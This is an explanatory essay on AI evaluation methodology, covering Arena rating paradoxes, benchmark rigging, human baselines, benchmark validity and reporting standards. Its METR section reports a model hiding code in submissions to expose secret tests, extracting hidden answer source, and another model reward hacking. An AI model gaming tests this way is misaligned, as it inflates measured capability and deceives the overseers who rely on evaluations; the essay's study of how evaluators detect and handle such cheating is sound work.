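Adding a model to a comparison can change the gap between two other models' average win rates without changing the gap between their ratings. With only models A and B, A's average win rate is 70% and B's is 30%, a lead of 40 points. When C joins and every pair meets equally often, A's average rises to 77% and B's to 50%, so the lead shrinks to 27 points. A and B themselves have not changed, and the gap between their ratings is still 0.85.

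This stability holds only if the votes fit the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose instead that A beats B 55% of the time and C 60% of the time, while B beats C 80% of the time. When only A and B are compared, A ranks first. If C is added and each pair gets 100 votes, A has 115 wins and B has 125. The fitted ratings then put B first because it beats C more often than A does. They also imply that B would beat A about 54% of the time, although A wins most of their direct matches. If few votes involved C, A would stay ahead, so the ranking can also depend on how the website pairs models.

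Real votes depart from the model. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, tested it on data from Chatbot Arena and seven games and rejected it for all eight. Yet on the Arena votes, Elo predicted the next result slightly better than two more flexible methods, including one that used each pair's own record. Tang and colleagues also caution that Elo can give inconsistent rankings under arbitrary matchmaking, even when the players have a true order. A ranking can thus usefully summarize the votes without giving the right odds for every pair.

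### Near-copies in Chatbot Arena

*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models and found that the odds are least trustworthy for closely related models. The paper starts from Luce's choice axiom (1959), which holds that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on what else is available. The standard counterexample is a commuter who is equally likely to take a car or a red bus. If a blue bus joins the route, the axiom implies that the chance of taking the car falls from a half to a third. In reality, the blue bus would mostly replace trips on the red one.

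Arena voters see only two answers at a time, so their votes can't be used to test the axiom directly. But they can be used to test the rule that rating gaps add up, so that the gap between A and C equals the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. The researchers expected this rule to fail for near-copies, because people compare two similar answers on the few details that differ, so the better one wins more often than its general appeal suggests.

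They added a multiplier *k* to the gap in ratings, so that

log-odds = *k* · (*θ*(A) − *θ*(B)),

and set *k* to 1 for unrelated models. It came out at 1.37 for versions of one model, 1.26 for different sizes from one generation, and 1.12 for other models from the same company. With a multiplier of 1.37, a predicted win rate of 70% becomes 76%. Llama 3 70B, for instance, beat its smaller sibling Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of 7,797 decisive votes, while their results against other models implied 60.3%.

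The figure for versions depends on how ties are treated, and ties were more common between related models. It falls to about 1.2 if ties stay in the analysis, whereas the other two figures change less under a model that gives ties their own probability. A smaller set of votes from 2025 shows effects in the same direction, but the interval for each kind of relation reaches or nearly reaches 1.

Correcting for this hardly affects the leaderboard. No model moved by more than three places, and no two related models swapped places, because about 89% of the votes were between unrelated models. The correction matters more to a company that wants to know how often its new version beats the old one. Bakshi and colleagues calculate that the company would need about 260 votes directly comparing the two versions to estimate that win rate to within about 3 points. Votes comparing them with other models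 would leave an error of about 2.5 points, however many the company collected.

In a test of the axiom, four LLM judges chose among three answers. Replacing an unrelated answer with a near-copy of answer A raised the odds that judges chose the third answer over A by about 10%, as the bus example predicts. But within individual prompts, the average shift was much smaller and could have been zero. Sibling models tend to do well or badly on the same prompts, which may explain part of the effect.

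### Win rates across tasks

Benchmarks that combine many tasks can also rank models by average win rate, but adding other models can change the order. Suppose A beats B on the first two of three tasks and loses on the third, so A leads when only the two are compared. Now add C and D, which score below both on the first two tasks but between B and A on the third. A beats all three rivals on two tasks and none on the third, for an average win rate of 67%. B beats two rivals on each of the first two tasks and all three on the third, for 78%, and takes the lead. Adding C and D would not change the order of A and B under average scores or under a pairwise majority rule, which places one model above another if it wins on more tasks. However, the majority rule can produce a cycle, with A ahead of B, B ahead of C and C ahead of A.

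Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, compared rules for ranking models by asking how many tasks a developer would have to cheat on to reach first place. They treat tasks as voters and models as candidates, so training a model on a task's test data is like bribing a voter to rank that candidate higher. They proved that finding the smallest set of tasks is NP-hard when models are ranked by average win rate, which means that no known method can do it quickly in every case.

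That proof offers little practical protection, because ordinary optimisation software solved the problem for two real leaderboards. The table gives the number of tasks needed for a typical model, assuming cheating on a task always produces a perfect score.

| Ranking rule | MMLU (57 subjects, 22 models) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks, 4,507 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 | 13 |
| Median score | 23 | 12 |
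| Pairwise majority | 29 | 12 |
| Average win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

Average win rate is clearly the hardest ranking method to rig for a typical model, but cheating is most worthwhile for models already near the top. On BIG-Bench Hard, 0.49% of models could reach first place by cheating on at most five tasks under average win rate, compared with 0.33% under pairwise majority and about 1% under average score. The first two figures are too close to show which of those methods is harder to rig.

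HELM, a large collection of benchmarks, originally used average win rate because its tasks had different metrics, which make little sense to average. In 2025 its main capability leaderboard switched to average scores, partly because a model's win rate depends on which other models are included. Gordienko and colleagues show that this switch reduces resistance to cheating.

### When a success is doubtful

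Even when a task has an automatic test, someone may need to judge what counts as success. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks in June 2026 and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same basic harness. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

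| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | – |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. The interval for the standard rule accounts for random variation in the data but not for the choice of rule, and the figures from both alternative rules fall outside it.

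An invented example shows how the gap becomes so large. Suppose an agent attempts a 16-hour task ten times, with three honest successes, three honest failures and four cheats. Its success rate is 30% if cheats count as failures, 50% if the evaluator drops them and 70% if they count as successes. With the typical slope of 0.6 on METR's curve and no other data, these rates correspond to horizons of about 6, 16 and 43 hours. For Sol, dropping the cheats left no data for several of the long tasks that most affect the horizon.

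The standard rule, which counts cheating as failure, makes sense if the claim is that the system will do a task as instructed. It can understate capability, because a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting cheats as successes assumes that it always could have. Excluding those attempts assumes that the model would have done as well on them as on similar ones where it did not cheat, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly when it is stuck.

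All three rules also depend on detecting cheating. According to METR's description of its current procedure, language models, keyword searches and people flag suspicious runs, which several reviewers then check. A run with undetected cheating counts as an honest success. The rate of cheating may change with the harness's prompts and the exact wording of the task, so a clearer instruction could change the measured horizon even if the model's skill stayed the same. METR concluded from other benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend that Sol was probably not far beyond other leading models.

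## People and other benchmarks as yardsticks

METR's time horizon depends on how quickly people complete its tasks, as well as on the treatment of cheating. If the people whose times were measured had worked more slowly, every model would have a longer horizon. Any claim that a system is "better than humans" also depends on who took the test, how long they had, what tools they used, and whether the system has to beat their average, their best or the group as a whole.

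### Average, best and pooled scores

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. The test-taker sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports that the average human test-taker scores 60% and a human panel scores 100%. A system that scores 80% therefore does better than the average human test-taker but worse than the panel.

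*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes the testing behind these figures. The researchers paid 407 people from many occupations $115–150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each task solved. Participants succeeded in 62% of 13,405 attempts, many of which were at puzzles later left out of the benchmark. On the puzzles that were included, the success rate was 66% across all attempts and 75% when the researchers combined results by task. They counted an attempt whenever someone looked at a puzzle for more than five seconds, so people who gave up quickly lowered the average.

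The 100% means that at least two people on the panel solved each task, though no one person had to solve them all. The researchers dropped any task that fewer than two people could solve, so the selection rule guaranteed the score.

Even without selection, pooling raises scores a lot. Suppose seven people each have a 60% chance of solving any given task, independently. The chance that at least two of them solve it is

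1 − 0.4⁷ − 7 × 0.6 × 0.4⁶ = 98%.

A model with the same 60% chance would also reach 98% if it had seven attempts and needed two successes. The pooled score is good evidence that the puzzles are solvable, which is what ARC Prize wanted to establish, but it's a poor yardstick for a model that gets one or two attempts.

The predecessor, ARC-AGI-1, shows how loosely people can use the word "human". *H-ARC* (2024) gave each puzzle to about ten people recruited online, and 98.8% of the puzzles were solved by at least one person. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%, and that together they solved all of them. In late 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 88% on another hidden set, at an estimated $20,000 per task. Chollet and colleagues write that it passed the "nominal human baseline", although it scored lower than either of those two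 people.

When a system is compared with the best human, the score it has to beat rises with the number of people tested. If people's scores follow a bell curve with an average of 60% and a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of ten people will score about 75% on average, and the best of a thousand about 92%. The claim that a system beat the best human tested can therefore be weak or very strong, depending on how many people took the test.

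In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose reporting the share of people a system outperforms. They would compare the system with a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who get the same instructions, answer format and tools. They prefer the 99th percentile to the maximum score because the uncertainty of a maximum is hard to estimate. This method suits broad mental abilities such as memory and attention. It would be much less useful for cybersecurity, where most adults would score close to zero and almost any working system would outperform 99% of them.

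### How METR measures people

METR hired skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A main author of its time-horizon paper notes that top engineers, such as those at AI laboratories, would be faster. Using their times would shorten the measured length of the tasks and so reduce every model's horizon.

METR also left human attempts that failed out of its time estimates, because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. Suppose two people finish a task in two and three hours, and a third gives up after eight. Without the third person, the geometric mean is √(2 × 3) = 2.4 hours. If the evaluator assumes the third person would have needed at least eight hours, the mean is at least ∛(2 × 3 × 8) = 3.6 hours. Counting failures this way would increase the estimated task lengths and the models' horizons. Leaving them out is reasonable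 if people fail because they lose interest, but it makes tasks look too short if people fail because the task is hard.

Human task times also depend on the kind of average used. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the arithmetic mean is 2.5 hours and the geometric mean, √(1 × 4), is 2 hours. METR uses the geometric mean, which gives less weight to very slow people. It estimates that the arithmetic mean would raise average task times by about 25%.

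A uniform 25% increase would raise every horizon by 25% and leave the doubling time unchanged. If horizons double every four months, the increase would move a model forward on the trend by about five and a half weeks, since a 25% increase is roughly a third of a doubling on a logarithmic scale. Such conventions therefore matter little for the long-run trend, as long as METR applies them consistently, but they matter more for a claim that a system can do a full day's work.

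Errors that grow with task length are more serious. As of January 2026, most of METR's longer tasks had no human baseline, only an estimate of how long a person would take. METR expects such errors to have little effect on the long-run doubling time because its tasks range in length by a factor of roughly 10,000. But METR researcher Tom Cunningham has pointed out that systematic errors in the long tasks could distort how much progress seemed to accelerate in 2025.

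### How much time each side gets

Whether people or AI agents score higher sometimes depends mainly on how much time they have. RE-Bench, which METR researchers introduced in 2024, consists of seven open-ended tasks in machine-learning research. Wijk, Lin and colleagues compared AI agents with 61 experts, who made 71 attempts of eight hours each. With a total of two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the best agents, and with 32 hours, divided among several attempts, they scored twice as high as the best agent.

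Agents of that period progressed quickly at first but gained little from more time, while people started slowly and kept improving. Someone could have claimed that AI was far better than experts at research engineering by reporting only the two-hour result, or the opposite by reporting only the 32-hour result. Those agents are long out of date, but a comparison at one time limit still has this weakness when people and agents improve at different rates.

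Evaluators can also measure effort by something other than time. *ARC-AGI-3* counts moves, which is a sensible way to penalise blind trial and error. But the count leaves out reasoning, tool calls and other internal steps, so a system that simulates a thousand moves in its own code before making the right one looks as efficient as a person who sees the answer immediately.

### Matching the conditions

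In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) took unusual care to give people and models the same conditions. To measure skill in choosing experiments and interpreting the results separately from programming ability, they had the same agent, Claude Opus 4.8, write and run all the code. They gave it descriptions of experiments without telling it whether a person or a model had written them. Each researcher, human or AI, had 40 hours of computing on one graphics processor and 120 hours of elapsed time.

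The 24 human experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two attempted each of the eight tasks. The main result is a compute multiplier:

multiplier = computing time the expert needs to reach a score / computing time the model needs to reach the same score.

If an expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.30, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Claude Fable 5.1 had a multiplier of 1.68 on the seven tasks it did not refuse, but with an interval from 0.76 to 3.81, so it may have been no better than the experts. The intervals are wide mainly because there are few tasks and the multiplier varies greatly from one to another.

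Experts and models were matched more closely in their working conditions than in how their scores were summarized. For each task, Jaffe and Sherburn used the best expert attempt but averaged a model's results over six runs. Tasks had three experts on average, and if results follow a bell curve, the best of three would be about 0.85 standard deviations above a typical expert's result. That makes the models' lead more impressive. The experts also got four to 16 paid hours to read up on the relevant field before they started.

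The comparison did not match costs. An average expert attempt cost $9,123, including salary, and an average Opus 5.5 run cost $282, so the price of one expert attempt would pay for about 32 runs. An evaluator cannot match both computing time and money when one side is so much cheaper. Matching computing time is the better choice for learning who makes better use of scarce processors, while matching money is better for deciding how to spend a research budget.

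The tasks also gave researchers a clear score to improve, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from the models on four tasks, the multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. That doesn't show that experts would win under those conditions, because they had only done the version with visible scores and might have done worse too. With only four tasks, the drop could also be due to chance.

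The experts were not allowed to use AI to design experiments or interpret results, so the comparison is with experts working in a way that is probably becoming rare. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, object to comparing a lone AI with a lone human and argue that evaluators should also test people and AI working together. They cite a study in which such teams judged the quality of medical evidence more accurately than either did alone, but also research finding that an AI teammate often harms coordination and trust. The solo comparison may matter to a company choosing between hiring an expert and running a model, but a company that already employs the expert needs to know what the two can do together, which neither solo score measures.

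Most human baselines are much less careful than TasteVal's. In *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) checked 115 of them against a list of recommendations for designing, running and reporting such tests. They conclude that the methods are not rigorous or well documented enough to support reliable comparisons between people and AI. Poor documentation is a serious fault because readers who don't know who took the test can't tell whether a system beat specialists or tired crowd workers. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, developers should state how the human test differed from the AI test.

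### When benchmarks should agree

A human baseline helps evaluators interpret a score, but it doesn't show what ability the test measures. To find that out, they can compare the benchmark with others. Convergent validity means that tests of the same ability agree, and discriminant validity means that tests of different abilities agree less. If a new mathematics benchmark ranks models in much the same order as older ones, that is evidence of convergent validity. If it agrees just as well with benchmarks of legal knowledge, it may not be measuring mathematics in particular.

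The psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske combined the two ideas in 1959 in the multitrait–multimethod matrix. The evaluator measures each of several traits (abilities, in this case) by each of several methods, and then calculates the correlation between every pair of results. Here is an invented example in which many models take tests of mathematics and law, each in a multiple-choice version and a written version marked by an LLM judge:

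| | Maths, multiple-choice | Maths, written | Law, multiple-choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, written | 0.50 | | |
| Law, multiple-choice | 0.70 | 0.30 | |
| Law, written | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

The two mathematics tests, which differ in format, correlate at 0.50, as do the two law tests. Tests of different subjects in the same format correlate at 0.70. A model's score on one of these tests therefore predicts its score on the other subject in the same format better than its score on the same subject in a different format. Taken alone, the 0.50 correlations would look like reasonable convergent validity.

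The matrix also makes it possible to estimate how much each influence contributes. Suppose each score is the sum of four unrelated parts, which are general ability, subject, format and chance, and that their shares of the variance are *g*, *t*, *m* and *e*. Two tests correlate to the extent that they share these parts:

- different subject and different format: *g* = 0.30
- same subject only: *g* + *t* = 0.50
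- same format only: *g* + *m* = 0.70

Skill in the particular subject (*t*) therefore accounts for only 0.20 of the variance, half as much as skill with the format (*m*), which accounts for 0.40. The remaining 0.10 is chance. An evaluator who had only the two mathematics tests would see their correlation of 0.50 but could not tell that most of it came from general ability.

Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinates of Capability*, suggest treating paraphrases, assigned roles and languages as the methods in such a matrix. If a model's answers shift only when the question is in another language, the problem comes from that method, whereas shifts under every method suggest that the model is generally unstable. They propose this framework without testing it, and they exclude arithmetic and code because changing a single character can change the whole meaning.

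### Fifty-six benchmarks compared

Published benchmarks rarely form a neat matrix, because different people built them for different purposes. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) therefore adapted the method in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was meant to measure. Seventeen covered capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge, and 39 covered safety concepts such as bias, privacy and refusal of harmful requests. They then correlated the models' rankings on every pair of benchmarks.

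They dropped four benchmarks on which the best models barely outscored the middle ones, and four on which scores seemed to depend on following the answer format. Among the remaining 48, capability benchmarks agreed consistently with others measuring the same concept, but safety benchmarks often did not. For bias, refusal and the detection of unsafe content, many correlations were close to zero or negative.

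Reasoning benchmarks often agreed with knowledge benchmarks as closely as they agreed with each other, so the rankings gave little reason to treat reasoning and knowledge as separate abilities. Summarisation was the only capability that the rankings separated from the others.

Desai and colleagues checked this using models' answers to individual questions. For each pair of benchmarks, they predicted which questions a model would get right, first using a single ability for both benchmarks and then using a separate ability for each. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that the prediction ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. A larger gain in AUC from using separate abilities means the two benchmarks measure more distinct things.

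| Pair of benchmarks | Average gain in AUC from separate abilities |
|---|---|
| Same capability concept | 0.012 |
| Reasoning and knowledge | 0.011 |
| Same safety concept | 0.032 |
| Refusal and over-refusal | 0.062 |

Two safety benchmarks with the same label were more distinct, on average, than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark. The largest gain was between refusal and over-refusal, which measures whether a model turns down harmless requests. Models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones, so models that rank high on one benchmark tend to rank low on the other. The over-refusal tests therefore captured something that refusal tests miss, as their designers intended.

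Well-made safety benchmarks can agree only weakly with one another because they may measure different things under the same name. "Bias", for example, can mean choosing a stereotyped answer, making unequal predictions about income, or failing to treat groups differently when the situation calls for it, and a model could do well on one of these and badly on another. When agreement is weak, a developer who reports a good score on one bias benchmark has shown little about how the model would do on the others.

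### Agreement that comes from format

In some cases, how closely scores agreed depended more on the design of the tests than on the concept being tested. Scores for gender bias and racial bias on the same benchmark agreed better than scores for gender bias on two different benchmarks. A multiple-choice test of refusal grouped with other multiple-choice tests rather than with the refusal tests that an LLM judge had marked.

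Desai and colleagues used a regression to try to separate the influence of shared format from that of shared concept, using benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal. When they grouped the benchmarks by whether an LLM judge marked them, sharing a format strongly predicted agreement (a coefficient of 0.53), but sharing a concept did not (−0.06).

This evidence is weaker than it looks because, among those three concepts, every benchmark with an LLM judge tested refusal, and only one refusal benchmark had no judge. The regression therefore had very little data for separating the effect of using a judge from the effect of testing refusal. The strong effect of format may largely reflect agreement between reasoning and comprehension tests, which general ability could also explain. When the researchers divided the formats into three kinds, concept did have an effect, about half as large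 as that of format (0.14 versus 0.28).

A better test would present the same refusal and reasoning questions in both formats, as Campbell and Fiske's design requires. Gringras's comparison of multiple-choice and open-ended questions was a small step in this direction, and there too the format changed which model looked best. Benchmarks that share a judge can also agree because that judge's preferences affect all their scores.

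### Agreement that comes from general ability

A larger model usually does better on almost everything. The open models in Desai and colleagues' study ranged from half a billion parameters to 685 billion, so many benchmarks would agree on their order even if they measured quite different skills. The partial correlation estimates how much agreement remains between two tests, 1 and 2, among models of the same size:

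*r*(12 given size) = (*r*(12) − *r*(1,size) · *r*(2,size)) / √[(1 − *r*(1,size)²)(1 − *r*(2,size)²)].

If two tests correlate at 0.80 with each other and each correlates at 0.85 with the logarithm of model size, their partial correlation controlling for size is (0.80 − 0.72)/(1 − 0.72), or about 0.28, so most of the apparent agreement comes from size.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, addresses this problem with a statistical model. Psychologists look for a few hidden abilities that explain many test scores, but when researchers apply the same technique to language models, the main ability they find tends to be a stand-in for model size. Computer scientists use scaling laws to predict scores from size, but their methods ignore errors in the benchmarks. In Kearns's model, which combines the two approaches, size influences a set of abilities,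 and those abilities influence benchmark scores, with some error.

He fitted this model to results from a public leaderboard of open models. It removed the dominant factor that had seemed to track size, described the data more simply, and predicted scores on benchmarks left out of the fitting better than the scaling-law approach did. These results are encouraging evidence that benchmarks contain information about separate abilities. However, the method requires each model's size, which the companies behind leading closed models generally do not publish. Size is also a cause of ability, so simply subtracting its effect may remove real differences in ability along with the unwanted variation.

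General ability complicates a finding by Desai and colleagues about BBQ, which is often the only bias benchmark in commercial model releases. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by an average of 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). In one BBQ question, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and must answer who is strong. The correct answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A model might choose John because it is biased or because it reasons badly.

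BBQ accuracy may measure reasoning, as Desai and colleagues suggest. It may also measure general ability, which they acknowledge they did not control for. Either way, a stronger model can improve its score without becoming less biased. But comparing BBQ with other bias benchmarks cannot show that BBQ is the faulty one, because those benchmarks often disagree with each other.

### When benchmarks disagree

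Two benchmarks can also disagree simply because both are noisy. If they measure exactly the same ability, their expected correlation is only

√(reliability of the first × reliability of the second).

With one harness and 100 items, the example evaluation from generalizability theory had a reliability of 0.44. Two such evaluations with separate harnesses and items would correlate at about 0.44, even though they measured the same thing. An evaluator should therefore check each benchmark's reliability before treating a low correlation as a sign of different abilities.

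Desai and colleagues compared their results with those in HELM, a large collection of benchmarks. Their scores for the same three models had an average correlation with HELM's of 0.74 on ten benchmarks, but only 0.25 on four others that they later dropped for formatting problems. Three models are too few for a precise correlation, but the low figure prompted the researchers to read the answers. On bAbI, a set of short reasoning questions, the prompt told models to reply with a single word, but the answer to 52 of the 1,000 questions was a two-step route, such as "west north". Forty-seven of the 53 models scored zero on all 52.

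## What an evaluation report should state

The researchers who found the fault in bAbI could read the prompts and the models' answers. Someone who saw only the scores would have concluded that most of the models could not follow a two-step route. Most people who use evaluations see only a percentage and perhaps a ranking, and they want to know whether the result would hold in their own case.

A report should state the setting of each condition that could affect the score, and either how much the score changed when the evaluator varied that condition or that the evaluator didn't vary it. Suppose a company wants an agent to repair bugs in its software and reads that Model A scores 62% on a benchmark. The company's situation may match the test exactly in some respects, such as the programming language. Where it differs, the company needs to know how much varying that condition changed the score.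 If the evaluator never varied it, the company needs to know that too, because it will have to run its own test or accept the risk.

### From the reader's question to a list

An evaluation report should state its claim first, because the claim determines which conditions matter. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims about AI research tools into five levels. At the first level, the output merely looks like research. At the second, it passes defined checks. The third level requires evidence that the tool worked competently along the way, the fourth requires support from experts' judgments or users' results, and the fifth requires a real contribution to science. Most of the evaluations the paper classifies support only second-level claims.

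"Success" can have several meanings. On ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, one Claude setup wrote programs that ran for 92.2% of the tasks but completed only 32.4% of the tasks correctly, counting the best of three attempts at each.

The report has to identify the system by its exact model version, reasoning and sampling settings, provider and active safeguards. According to *STREAM (ChemBio)*, publishing results only for a version with safeguards makes the model look less dangerous than it would be if someone jailbroke it. For an agent, the report also has to state the harness and its version, the tools, the memory settings, the limits on steps, tokens, time and money, and how the evaluator treated crashes.

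A report should take particular care to state how many attempts the model made at each task. MLE-bench consists of 75 machine-learning competitions. With a named harness, 24 hours and one GPU, OpenAI's o1-preview reached medal level in 16.9% of single attempts. With eight attempts, it reached that level at least once in 34.1% of competitions. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the second figure would be 1 − 0.831⁸, or 77%. It was far lower because the successes were concentrated in the same few competitions, so a reader cannot work out one percentage from the other.

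The report should give the number, source, date, language and format of the test items, with at least one example. It should also describe any change to a published benchmark. To test its o3 model, OpenAI converted ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory protocols, from multiple-choice to open-ended questions to make it harder and more realistic. The change was sensible, but it left two different tests with the same name. The report should describe the scorer in as much detail as the items. For an LLM judge, it should give the version, the prompt and how often the judge agreed with people. If the report compares the model with people, readers need to know who they were and how their test differed from the model's.

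The report should give the number of runs and an uncertainty interval. AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?* gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95% interval from 74% to 89%. A second model with 87 correct answers would have an overlapping interval, so it might be no better.

A report that compares two systems should give an interval for the difference between their scores, because the systems' separate intervals can overlap even when the difference is statistically significant. For example, if two systems answer 830 and 870 of 1,000 questions correctly, their 95% intervals overlap slightly (80.7% to 85.3% and 84.9% to 89.1%), but the 4-point gap is 2.5 standard errors. If both systems answered the same questions, the interval should be calculated from the difference on each question.

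Finally, readers need to know what else the evaluator tried. NAAIMES recommends recording each change to a prompt or marking scheme during development, the reason for it and its effect on the results. The best of several scores tends to be too high, and readers cannot correct for this if they see only the prompt that produced it. Suppose an evaluator tries twenty equally good prompts, and each score has an independent chance error with a standard deviation of 3 points. The best score will be, on average, about 5.6 points too high.

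### What existing proposals require

STREAM's checklist has 28 questions, some of which are alternatives. A developer who used an LLM judge and a human baseline would answer 23 of them. It covers how well a company reports its chemical and biological evaluations, not how good the evaluations are. OpenAI's playbook has a shorter list for outside evaluators of frontier models. The two lists complement each other surprisingly well:

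| A reader needs to know | STREAM's checklist | OpenAI's list |
|---|---|---|
| What result would have changed the conclusion | yes | no |
| Model version and active safeguards | yes | yes |
| Harness and tools | as part of elicitation | yes |
| Budget | no separate line | steps, tokens, attempts, time and cost |
| Machine and memory limits | no | no |
| Tasks | number, type and an example | enough to show which skills they test |
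| Scorer | yes, with checks against other graders | method, for comparisons |
| Human baseline | yes, or a reason for having none | no |
| Number of runs and uncertainty | yes | no |
| Results under other conditions | yes | partly |
| Cheating, contamination and test awareness | no separate line | yes |

The gaps partly reflect what each list is for. STREAM was mainly designed to cover written questions about biology, where memory limits rarely matter. Memory limits matter a great deal for agents, so their absence from OpenAI's list is more serious. The lack of any request for an interval is also a clear weakness in a list meant to inform standards.

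OpenAI's strongest addition is its request that reports describe validity checks and their effect on the score. When METR tested GPT-5.4, it first estimated the model's time horizon at about 13 hours. Reviewers then found that some of the model's successes came from reward hacking, meaning it had exploited a shortcut in the task or scorer. Without those successes, the estimate was about 6 hours.

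STREAM has further criteria for how companies interpret results. Developers should state which results would rule a dangerous capability in or out, what would falsify their conclusions, and whether they registered those conditions in advance. They should also report notable disagreements about the results and how much time they allowed for interpreting the results before release. The checklist also includes results from alternative test conditions. A developer who tried none should say so, because otherwise readers can't tell whether a result held up under other conditions or was never tested under them.

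For *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice, extracted 730 recommendations and interviewed practitioners. They then built a website that fills in as much of each report as it can from existing databases. No field is compulsory, because evaluators seldom adopted earlier forms that they had to complete by hand.

The site traces every score to an exact part of a benchmark. For example, "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" refers to accuracy on the advanced problems in MATH-500, a smaller version of the benchmark, as reported by the company Artificial Analysis. Readers can therefore see when two reports use one name for different tests. However, the site leaves out decisions that seldom appear in published results, such as pilot runs and changes made partway through. An evaluator can use those decisions to select a favourable result, so Evaluation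 Cards still need a separate record of the plan.

US guidance is still unsettled. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the draft NIST AI 800-2 in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. NAAIMES still built on that draft in July. The draft covers uncertainty, sharing data and transcripts, and qualified claims. It also warns that the statistical analysis may not account for prompt format or the task environment.

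In a comment on the draft, researchers at Princeton University argued that repeated runs should be required rather than optional. They also wanted claims to distinguish between agents that work under supervision and agents that work alone, since 90% accuracy may be enough with supervision but too low without it. The comment also gives a good reason to publish transcripts. In simulated customer service, the transcripts showed that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all models, which the final scores alone would not have revealed.

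These proposals are voluntary, but some companies have accepted firmer duties in Europe. According to NAAIMES, the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to have internal validity (the test supports its own conclusion), external validity (the result carries over to real conditions) and reproducibility (others can obtain the same result). Companies choose whether to sign the code, which offers one way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. The three requirements do not specify which facts a company must report with a score.

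### How far practice falls short

Anand audited research papers that use an LLM judge to compare systems. Five search queries, fixed in advance, found 628 papers from 2024 to 2026. Anand drew a random sample of 320, of which 312 could be coded and 227 contained a relevant comparison. A language model coded each paper. For each item, it had to quote the passage that supported its answer or mark the item as not stated.

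| What the paper states | Share of 227 papers |
|---|---|
| The name of the judge | 91% |
| The number of test items | 70% |
| Any measure of uncertainty | 46% |
| The judge's exact version | 39% |
| Whether the evaluation ran more than once | 20% |

About half of the papers therefore name a judge without giving the version that another researcher would need to repeat the test.

The coding seems sound for repeated runs. A person who coded papers without seeing the model's answers found that 16.7% stated whether the evaluation had run more than once, and the human and automated codings agreed closely (a kappa of 0.89). The figure for uncertainty is less firm; Anand gives a range of 46 to 67%. An earlier keyword search failed because it did not separate repeated training runs from repeated evaluations, and a paper can mention "five runs" without having repeated the test.

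Reuel and colleagues examined papers, leaderboards and company reports. Their database covers about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, it lacks at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result, such as the temperature or the prompt template.

That percentage is not necessarily as bad as it sounds. If there were five such settings and each was independently present half the time, 97% of results would lack at least one. Other figures from the audit are stronger evidence of poor documentation. The typical benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation fields filled in. Where a developer and an outside party had both reported the same result, the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of the reproducibility fields and the developers' contained none.

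A field may be missing from the database even if the developer disclosed the setting. The database relies on automatic extraction and volunteers' contributions, which can miss a temperature mentioned on page 80 of a company's report. Still, the missing field makes it just as hard for a reader to compare hundreds of results.

For 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score, so outsiders have rarely confirmed a result in public. When several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the audit's 5% threshold about half the time. Different settings could explain many of those gaps, but the missing fields make this hard to check.

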